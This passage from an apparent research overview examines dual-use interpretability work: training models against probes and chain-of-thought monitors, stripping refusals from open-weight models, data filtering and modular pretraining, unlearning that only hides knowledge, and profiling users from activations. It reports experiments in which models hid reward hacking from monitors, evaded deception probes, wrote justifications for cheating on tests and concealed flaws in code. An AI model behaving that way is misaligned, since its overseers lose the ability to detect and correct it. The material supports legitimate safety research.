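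Gemma's other abilities hardly changed. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks moved by one point at most. It made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not avoid errors by becoming vague. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers, it picked the trained model's answer in 50.9% of cases. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so its consistent mistakes could have inflated the result, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

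### Safety, reliability and raw capability

These methods have different kinds of benefits. A model that refuses more harmful requests is safer, one that invents fewer facts is more reliable, and one that can solve harder problems is more capable.

| Method | Safety | Reliability | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing data flagged by a probe | 63% fewer harmful responses | Not the aim | No loss on the tests used |
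| Reward shaping after data debugging | More refusals of harmful requests | Little effect on flattery | Much of DPO's gain kept |
| Preventative steering | Unplanned changes in both directions | Less hallucination | MMLU stable, fewer new facts learned |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Six to ten times less emergent misalignment | Not the aim | Weaker retention of wanted traits than with steering |
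| Feature rewards | Not the aim | 58% fewer hallucinations, 10% without the probes | Nearly unchanged |

None of these experiments made a model clearly better at hard problems, so they are weak evidence of a direct capabilities externality. An indirect one is more plausible. If probes can replace expensive graders, developers could extend reinforcement learning to many tasks they can't afford to check today. Prasad and colleagues want to try this for sycophancy and overlong code, and nothing restricts the approach to safety-related goals.

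The methods can also serve the opposite purpose. Reversing the sign in reward shaping strengthens a concept instead of suppressing it, and Bhalla and colleagues did this to make a model more playful. Likewise, someone who wanted to train refusals away could use a ranking of the examples that most damage them.

Goodfire's larger promises are forecasts that the experiments above do not demonstrate. McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn from far fewer examples, because a sentence of feedback contains much more information than a single score, and interpretability could direct that feedback to the relevant parts of the network. McGrath also predicts dramatically larger gains from the same computing power, and imagines a language model with a written constitution deciding what another model should learn from each example. McGrath says current techniques can shape only relatively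 simple behaviour, and the interview's host reports that McGrath and Balsam agree the techniques are probably not ready for the most advanced models.

If models could learn from fewer examples, as forecast, that would be a large gain in capability as well as control. McGrath writes that Goodfire neither wants nor is trying to build a self-improving superintelligence. But companies that are trying to build one could also use a published method for getting more out of every training example.

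## Whether training on internal signals spoils them as safety checks

A developer can use a dishonesty probe to penalise lies during training or to inspect the finished model, but training against the probe may make it unreliable for inspection. If the trained model gets a low score, it may have become honest, or it may still tell lies that the probe no longer detects. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming for it.

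*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises Matt MacDermott's example of how training models to pass a test can make it useless as a check. Suppose only 10 of 100 candidate training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developer intended, and a test judges 90% of models correctly. If the developer tries all 100 methods and discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains all the models to pass, and tricking the test is the easiest way to do so, a model that passes still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The debate is largely about whether probes are that easy to trick.

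### How the behaviour can outlast the signal

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, and its later layers produce a lie whenever the two add up to more than 1. While lying, the model has the activation (2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 gives this a score of 1 and flags it. Training that penalises positive scores could change the activation to (0, 0), and the model would stop lying. It could also change the activation to (0, 2), which would lower the probe's score to −1 but still give the later layers a total of 2, so they would produce the same lie. Both changes avoid the penalty equally well, so if raters like the lie, training favours the second.

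A new probe fitted to the changed activations would detect the second number and flag the lie again. Evading one probe therefore doesn't remove the information from the model. The greater danger is that continued training moves the information into a form that no available method can read.

A model can also get past a probe by changing what it writes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a 2026 experiment by the research organisation FAR.AI with models that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into their code. When the researchers trained against deception probes, some models' activations shifted until the probes stopped firing, while others got past the probes by writing justifications for the cheating. The models became honest when training included a large enough penalty from the probe and another for drifting from the original model.

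OpenAI had found a similar problem with written reasoning in 2025. It trained a model on programming tasks while another model read the reasoning and penalised signs of reward hacking. The model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in its reasoning. One commenter, Josh Levy, pointed out that the monitor saw the reasoning but not the model's actions, so hiding the intention was enough to avoid the penalty. An Anthropic experiment supports the idea that combined checks are harder to fool. Anthropic rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for hiding flaws in code, and reasoning helped the model do so against a code monitor or a reasoning monitor alone, but not against both together.

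The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, other things being equal, developers avoid training a model's written reasoning to look nice. But leaving the reasoning out of training does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained only to give safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too.

### Experiments with probes

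Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on ratings that gave it a reason to deceive. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant has some facts and can either answer a question about them truthfully or lie. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's records show that its app recommended unsuitable content to minors. Simulated raters preferred the lie about 73% of the time if a probe missed it, but seldom if the probe caught it.

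How often the model lied after training depended on the probe's accuracy and the training method. After reinforcement learning with a probe that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the model's answers were lies. With a probe that caught 57%, 93% were. After DPO with a probe that caught 82%, 15% were. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to the fact that in reinforcement learning the model tries out its own answers and is rewarded for lies the probe misses, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of answers. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also reduced lying when the probe was mediocre.

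The probe in this study always used the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so it must have missed lies because of their wording. With a very weak drift penalty, every answer followed the same template, which opened with a cautious phrase about initial reports. Many of the undetected lies still scored higher than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms.

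In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) checked whether new probes still worked after training. Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each of thousands of toxic comments, and either probes or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies for DPO. The table gives the new probes' AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

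| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training with the text classifier did the most damage to later probes, even though the classifier did not use activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the distinction that the probe relies on. They ran each version only once and call the results noisy. They also cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned during reinforcement learning to evade ordinary linear probes, but not probes with a more robust design.

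*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied more direct pressure by training with the gradient through the probe, which indicates exactly how to change the activations to lower the score. When the probe stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero while the model went on complying with many harmful requests. The researchers then updated the probes after every training step to keep up with the changing activations. This raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes. New linear probes fitted after training had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

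These AUCs come from labelled examples in the same dataset used for the training probes. They show that the model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text, but they are weaker evidence that a new probe would catch the lies the model still tells. Models trained with this method also often responded to harmful requests by producing garbled text or changing the subject instead of refusing. One answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe penalised harmful content without specifying what a good answer would be.

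In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) predicted that regularly retraining the probe would make the method more effective but also leave the model with activations that are hard to probe. Only the first effect appeared here, although longer training might still produce the second.

### The most forbidden technique

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the case against such training its name in March 2025. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows. Developers can use interpretability to examine the internal method by which a model produces an output, but they should train only on the output. Examining the method is how they find out that the model is misbehaving, and training on what they find teaches the model to hide its misbehaviour from the tools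 meant to reveal it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the point more briefly in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Nanda objects that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. In a reply to Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and then the activations that produced it, whereas one who trains on activations has no earlier stage left to check.

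Nanda responded that researchers can check activations in many ways. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes or models trained to answer questions about activations may still work. Nanda also doubted that interpretability had yet proved useful as a final check, but Anthropic's audits of Claude suggest that it is already useful enough that losing it would matter.

### Goodfire's replies

Goodfire wants to use interpretability throughout training, so this concern applies to it most. One of its replies is to run the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, as it did in its work on hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes chose corrections about equally well when they read the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, though they concede that further training might change this. Using a frozen copy offers limited protection, because Cundy and Gleave's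 models fooled a probe on the original model through wording alone. Prasad and colleagues also rewarded clear, relevant text, which should make such tricks harder but cannot rule them out.

Goodfire also recommends not working against the gradient, because training routes around a blocked component. Nanda explains that a gentler method might keep working when the model has an acceptable alternative that is nearly as easy to learn, because breaking the intervention then only has to be harder than learning that alternative.

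Critics reply that the training pressure moves to parts of the model nobody understands. Sorting a gradient into labelled features would prevent this only if the labels were correct and covered everything the model could use, and current sparse autoencoders fall well short of that. The return of misalignment in the BLOCK-EM experiments fits this criticism. Goodfire says its modifications have held up under the training it has tried, including billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. That is encouraging for hallucinations, where the model may find it easier to tell the truth than to fool the probe, but less so for behaviour that training strongly rewards.

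The third reply is to use different methods for training and testing. Training needs methods that use little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower methods that need more compute, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. Goodfire admits that the methods may miss the same problems, because many rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. It also describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

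### Byrnes's conditional defence

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about today's language models but thinks another kind of AI might avoid the problem. Byrnes uses the example of human compassion, in which people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system has some access to a person's beliefs, which makes it a naturally occurring case of linking internal signals to reward.

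On this account, the link works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs to predict the world better and desires in response to reward. A painful belief about a friend can therefore make someone want to help, but the reward does not directly change the belief to relieve the pain. A language model has no such division, so a penalty based on a probe's output can change the activations the probe measures.

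Byrnes later weakened the claim in a footnote. If an AI already has two plans for deceiving someone, only one of which triggers the probe, and it happens to try the undetected one, reward would make it more likely to do so again, though reward would not create that plan directly. One commenter suggested applying probe-based rewards only to the weights responsible for a language model's desires, but conceded that such weights may not exist.

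### How to tell honesty from concealment

For a convincing test, researchers would start with misbehaviour they can identify without the probe, such as answers that contradict a document the model has read. They would train one copy of the model with the probe and one without, and count the false answers from each. Then they would apply detectors not used in training, including a new probe fitted to the trained model's own answers and at least one other kind of detector.

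| Misbehaviour | Detectors kept out of training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Still work | Honest improvement |
| Continues | Still work | The model evades only the training probe |
| Continues | Fail | Concealment |
| Falls | Fail | Unclear, as misbehaviour may continue outside the test |

The experiments on toxicity and honesty covered much of this, but with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. No developer seems to have published such a test for activation probes on a frontier model. In February 2026, Nanda thought developers were unlikely to train on activations soon because it would complicate their software. A commenter disagreed and estimated that the changes would take a few days at most.

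The closest thing to a test on frontier models was accidental and involved written reasoning rather than internal signals. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the models grading answers during reinforcement learning sometimes also received the reasoning. This affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear drop in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

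Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. To illustrate the remaining concern, it gives a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader penalized only those. The affected grader handled 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalty would have applied to about 15 in every million. That would be too few to show up in OpenAI's overall measurements, but reinforcement learning at this scale might still have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed such warning signs. The review also reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed written reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet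 4.6.

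## Weakening the safety training of open-weight models

People have used research on how models represent refusal to remove it from open-weight models. Other methods could already do this, so the risk added by the research depends on how much cheaper and easier it made the removal, and on what the modified models can do. Some newer defences leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so an attacker gains little by removing its refusals.

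### What further training could already do

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, noted that people could remove the safeguards from open models by training them further, and then share the modified models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undid existing safeguards, even those designed to resist tampering. Further training for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards by accident. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes tests of 21 popular open-weight models, in which researchers were able to modify every model to bypass its safeguards.

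Interpretability mainly made it more convenient to remove safety training, which was already possible. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much more accessible. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified with the newer, interpretability-based method, compared with about 600 in 2024. These make up roughly 0.3% of the models on the site, which hosts more than 2 million according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

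These counts are a poor measure of harm. Several entries may be versions of the same model, and the total does not show how many people use them or for what. No one knows how many of the 6,000 would exist without the newer method, since their makers could have used further training instead. Once somebody has uploaded a modified model, everyone else only has to download it, whichever method the uploader used. The newer method therefore probably affects how many models get a modified version, and how soon, more than it affects the skill the final user needs.

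Many people have ordinary reasons for wanting a model with weakened safety training. Safety training can make models refuse harmless requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons or a security analyst's question about malware. Others object to political censorship. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. But a model that answers a novelist's questions about poisons may also answer someone who intends to poison a person.

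Some models have few refusals to remove. The British and American AI institutes examined Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Removing its refusals would therefore add almost nothing for such requests.

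In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to permanently rule out restrictions. Models have become far more capable since then. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, argues that people should expect all frontier models to eventually contain enough knowledge to give terrorists meaningful help without safeguards. The marginal risk of an easy method for removing refusals grows with that knowledge, even if the method stays the same. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, points out that the damage is also permanent.

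### Refusing and not knowing

CTC Sentinel stresses the difference between having dangerous knowledge and being willing to share it. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long stage before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then teaches it when to withhold an answer, but usually leaves the answer in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities underneath.

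A model that never learned a subject is harder to misuse. If its refusals are removed, it will try to help, but its answers will be wrong or vague. An attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable texts as well as computing power. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be the main obstacle. The biology texts in their experiments came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Those texts were fairly harmless stand-ins, and collecting dangerous material would probably require more expertise.

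Filtering harmful material out of the training data works only against harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model needs no rare facts to write insults, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text had not made another team's models consistently harder to tamper with. They suspect that models can pick up general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply, from almost any data, but learn precise scientific facts from a small share of the documents.

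### Filtering the training data

To test this defence, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. The strictest filter kept the roughly 92% of pretraining documents that passed a keyword check and discarded the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training, which reduced the share discarded from that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

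The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

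The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, more than ten times what protections added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two AI chips, and anyone able to train for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands more. They also warn that a different attack might have worked better.

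Filtered models used a passage containing the answer about as well as unfiltered models did, so filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing information. A second defence, circuit breaking, mostly prevented this by training the model to scramble the activations that harmful text produces. Here, knowledge of a model's internals helps the defender. Circuit breaking alone soon stopped working when the model was trained further, even on harmless text. The two defences together worked best overall, but no combination resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage. Such an attacker may not need the model, though, if they can already find the right passage.

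It is uncertain how well these results carry over to the largest models, since Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

Actively suppressing a subject during pretraining may protect a model better than leaving it out of the training data. *DETER* (2026) tested this on models with up to 1 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. The suppressed models needed substantially more tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model than did models trained on filtered data or models that went through unlearning later. The suppressed models also lost little of their other abilities.

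### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a related idea to a far larger model in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training texts and the reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to preserve general coding skills. It did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot compared the result with a similar version trained without the cuts, using its own test of exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

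| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. Exploiting software probably requires much of the same skill as writing and repairing it. DeepSeek's open model already did better than the released version on Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro did not exceed what open models could do, but it would have without the cuts. Judged by marginal risk, the cuts achieved their aim, although they left a very capable hacking model open to anyone.

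The effect on ordinary coding is less clear. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. That makes a large loss unlikely, but confirming this would require a score for the unmodified version.

Moonshot also cut material only from the later training, rather than filtering the model's data from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, and Maier (2026) likewise concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two share a base. Cutting material from the later training cannot remove what K3 had already learned. The results of O'Brien and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that K3.1 Pro would resist an attacker who trained it further on hacking. The comparison with the uncut version measures what the model can do as released, before an attacker trains it further.

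### An off switch for dual-use knowledge

Filtering also removes knowledge that is often useful. Virology helps people develop vaccines, and people who defend software need to know how attacks work. A developer that wanted to offer vetted laboratories a model with this knowledge and the public a model without it would have to train both.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a project by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, proposes a way to get models with and without dual-use knowledge from one training run. The method, GRAM, adds extra units to every layer of a transformer and divides them into modules, one for each kind of dual-use knowledge. The model trains on general text as usual. When it trains on a virology text, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next token, but training changes only the virology module. The virology knowledge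 therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete or keep for trusted users. With four modules that can each be on or off, one run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

The researchers first tried GRAM on children's stories, where switching off a topic worked almost as well as never training on it. They then tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a module removed the knowledge about as effectively as filtering it out of the training data, without lowering general performance. Retraining the model to recover the knowledge was also about as hard as it was after filtering, while an unlearning method applied after training was easy to undo. AE Studio's summary of the same title says the model in this second test had 800 million weights.

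GRAM worked as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, switching a module on or off made more difference, and getting around the protection was relatively harder. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete harmful tasks, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Moonshot's scores suggest this could be true of hacking.

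Before releasing a model's weights, the developer would have to delete the modules rather than just switch them off, because anyone with the complete file could switch them back on. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* presents the method as a way to make open models safer and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called it promising for this purpose.

### Unlearning often hides knowledge

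Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, which would be a cheaper solution if it worked. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on open-weight models appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They used questions from a standard cybersecurity set. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still assigned the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

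A week later, Microsoft Research reported similar doubts. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten information when given standard tests, but not when the researchers changed the questions or chose prompts strategically.

It is hard to tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge without a model whose contents are known. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, created such models by inventing 156 people and teaching small language models the birth cities of most of them. One model never learned about 48 of these people. Others learned about them and then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so the facts had to remain in the model.

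The two kinds of model were almost impossible to tell apart by their answers (AUC 0.51 to 0.58). Tests that read the activations or retrained the model separated them better (AUC 0.65 to 1.00). Kaleem then applied the same tests to ordinary unlearning methods, and the results conflicted. Linear probes detected no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never learned them. But when Kaleem retrained the unlearned models on half of the people they were meant to forget, the models also got much better at naming the birth cities of the other half. A negative probe result is therefore not enough to certify that knowledge is gone.

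The unlearned models gave the correct city a far lower probability than a model that had never been trained on information about the person and so had no such knowledge to suppress. This was one warning sign visible without access to the models' internals. All the models in this study had fewer than 600 million weights, and the test requires a comparable model that never learned the facts, which is expensive to train at full scale.

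### Whether publication helped defenders

Published attacks clearly influenced this research. O'Brien and colleagues say they turned from fine-tuning to pretraining data partly because tampering had undone safeguards in a long series of experiments. Without these attacks, defenders might have believed that refusals were hard to remove and kept relying on them until open models became much more dangerous.

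Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for work on sturdier safeguards. Most of the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues cite used further training, and those attacks alone would have justified that work. Interpretability helped explain why existing safeguards were so shallow, contributed to circuit breaking, and gave researchers better ways to check unlearning. None of this required an easy-to-use tool for removing refusals, so the benefit of disclosing a weakness does not automatically justify releasing tools that exploit it.

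The warning also helped only the developers who acted on it. Kimi K3's weights had been public for about three months by the time Moonshot made its cuts.

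## Reading user attributes and private text from activations

Access to a model's activations also affects its users' privacy. The model may represent a user's age, gender or income in a form that a probe can read, and stored activations may reveal exactly what the user wrote. Researchers have recovered short prompts from activations without error, but probes often misjudge the traits of real users.

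### TalkTuner

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for inferred user traits in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot. Real conversations labelled with users' traits are scarce, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to simulate users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They generated about 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait. The categories were coarse, with four age groups, two genders, and three levels each for education and status. The team dropped a non-binary category because gender identity and sexual orientation were often mixed up in the generated conversations.

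They trained two linear probes for each trait. The reading probe uses the activation that follows an added prompt about the user, and it was right 94% to 98% of the time. The control probe uses the activation at the end of the user's own message. It was slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, but its weights can serve as a steering vector that makes the model reply as if the user were, say, an older adult.

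TalkTuner is a dashboard that shows the probes' readings next to the chat and updates them as the conversation continues. Users can change a reading to steer the model and compare the replies. In a study, the 19 participants liked seeing the model's internal state. It helped them notice biased replies and made them feel more in control, though some worried about privacy.

Users can feel in control without making safer choices. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested a similar display with people designing their own chatbots. The display predicted each chatbot's personality from the model's internals. Participants needed this help because they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The display increased their trust but did not change their behaviour in the way the researchers expected.

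### How much the wording gives away

TalkTuner's high accuracy does not mean that activations reveal more than the conversation does. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the same conversations, using only counts of words and short letter sequences.

| Trait | Guessing | Text classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
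| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The reading probes' small leads are within the margin of error. The text was easy to classify because the language models had written it to display the trait. Some of the clues were also specific to the model playing the user, since accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy on this data cannot show whether the model represents its user's traits.

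Activations also can't contain anything about a particular user that the text doesn't, because the model computes them from the text. Anyone with the conversation and the model's weights could compute the same activations. A probe can still show what the model has inferred, which may differ from the truth.

### Inferences about real users

*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study of several open-weight models. The researchers took probes trained on role-played conversations and tested them on comments by real Reddit users. The probes predicted the users' self-reported gender with 89.5% accuracy. The researchers also edited the models' internal representations of the user and compared how the models replied to 120 requests. The edits had the same effects as stating the trait in the conversation, which is better evidence than probe accuracy that the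 models use these representations.

Probes recover less about users from ordinary chatbot conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two collections of conversations by people who had reported their own traits. The best probes reached an F1 score of about 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups, and about 40 when choosing among all groups. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases the probe finds. The probes did better than simple baselines in some layers, but not well enough to profile individuals reliably.

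A larger model, Kimi K2.6, didn't solve the problem. Asked to guess seven traits from a single conversation, it did better than always naming the most common group on only two, gender and English proficiency.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what is true of a user from what the model's replies imply about them. If a model recommends a dress for a wedding, for example, it has treated the user as a woman. The researchers, at Transluce, fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about the original's activations. On real conversations, the copy's answers matched users' self-reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the original model directly. The copy's answers matched the gender implied by the original's replies 73% of the time. Reading activations therefore seems more useful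 for finding out how a model treats someone than who that person is.

For the 70-billion-parameter version, the corresponding method identified users' gender correctly 47% of the time. Asking the model an open-ended question gave the right answer 26% of the time, and asking a multiple-choice question did so 6% of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve. Natural language autoencoders can also reveal such traits.

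Some errors come from a default. In a replication of the TalkTuner probes, *What gives you away* reports that a neutral message gets a 94% probability of coming from a man. The effect of further evidence is easiest to see in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 0.94 probability that the user is male corresponds to log-odds of 2.75. The phrase "dad of three" adds another 2.75, which raises the probability to 99.6%. "Mum of three" subtracts 2.75, which leaves log-odds of 0, or a probability of 50%. The mother's message ends up undecided because the starting point was so far towards "male". A probe with only two classes has no output for missing evidence, so *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) added a "no information" class to its probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status.

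A trait can also be present in the activations without affecting the replies. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on requests signed with men's or women's names. Probes could tell the names apart with up to 72% accuracy, but the names had no effect on the replies. Wording associated with one gender was easier to read from the activations, and it did affect the replies.

### Profiling from text alone

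Anyone who has the conversations can profile users without examining a model's internals. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which users described themselves, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer traits from the rest. Its weighted F1 scores, out of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

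These averages hide systematic errors. The model classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as living elsewhere, often in the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its written explanations relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that people who ask technical questions are male. Profiling can therefore harm people who fit the stereotype by revealing their personal attributes, and it can also harm everyone else by misrepresenting them.

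Search histories and advertisements also reveal personal traits. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, Zaman and Garimella also had search and video histories. Searches were better for inferring religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations were better for age, education and voting preference. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed people's education from the ads they saw with 51% accuracy and their employment with 53%, compared with 34% and 38% for human guessers.

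For a provider that keeps transcripts, probes add risk mostly by making it cheaper to profile users. A probe could also run during the conversation without producing a transcript of its own, which would make the profiling harder for outsiders to notice.

### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

Probes are also useful for protecting privacy because they take little compute. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents, so that software can filter them out before further processing. Rakuten did not want to train on customers' personal data, so the probes were trained on invented messages in English and Japanese and had to work on real ones.

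The system runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, which works alongside the main model, and a sparse autoencoder converts Llama's activations into features. A classifier then labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. Probes on these features performed better on real messages than probes on the raw activations, contrary to most earlier comparisons.

Probes on Llama's activations found the data far more accurately than prompting the same model did, with an F1 score of 96% compared with 51%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 reached comparable accuracy when prompted, but at about 10 and 500 times the cost, respectively. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task and without access to Llama's activations, found as many items with exactly the right boundaries as the probes did, and more when partial matches counted.

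Goodfire's main argument for probes is that they are flexible, since a company that already runs the second model can add more at almost no extra cost. Adding a probe for political views would cost as little as adding one for phone numbers.

Probes can also help researchers find bias. To see which words led to an inference, Chen and colleagues removed single words from a message in their 2025 follow-up and measured how much the probe's reading changed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the individual units involved in such an inference. In one example, a user mentions liking the gym and heavy weights, and the model fills in "male" in an imagined Wikipedia biography. A developer who knows which units produce that answer can test whether they also affect the model's advice.

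### Why activations can determine the text

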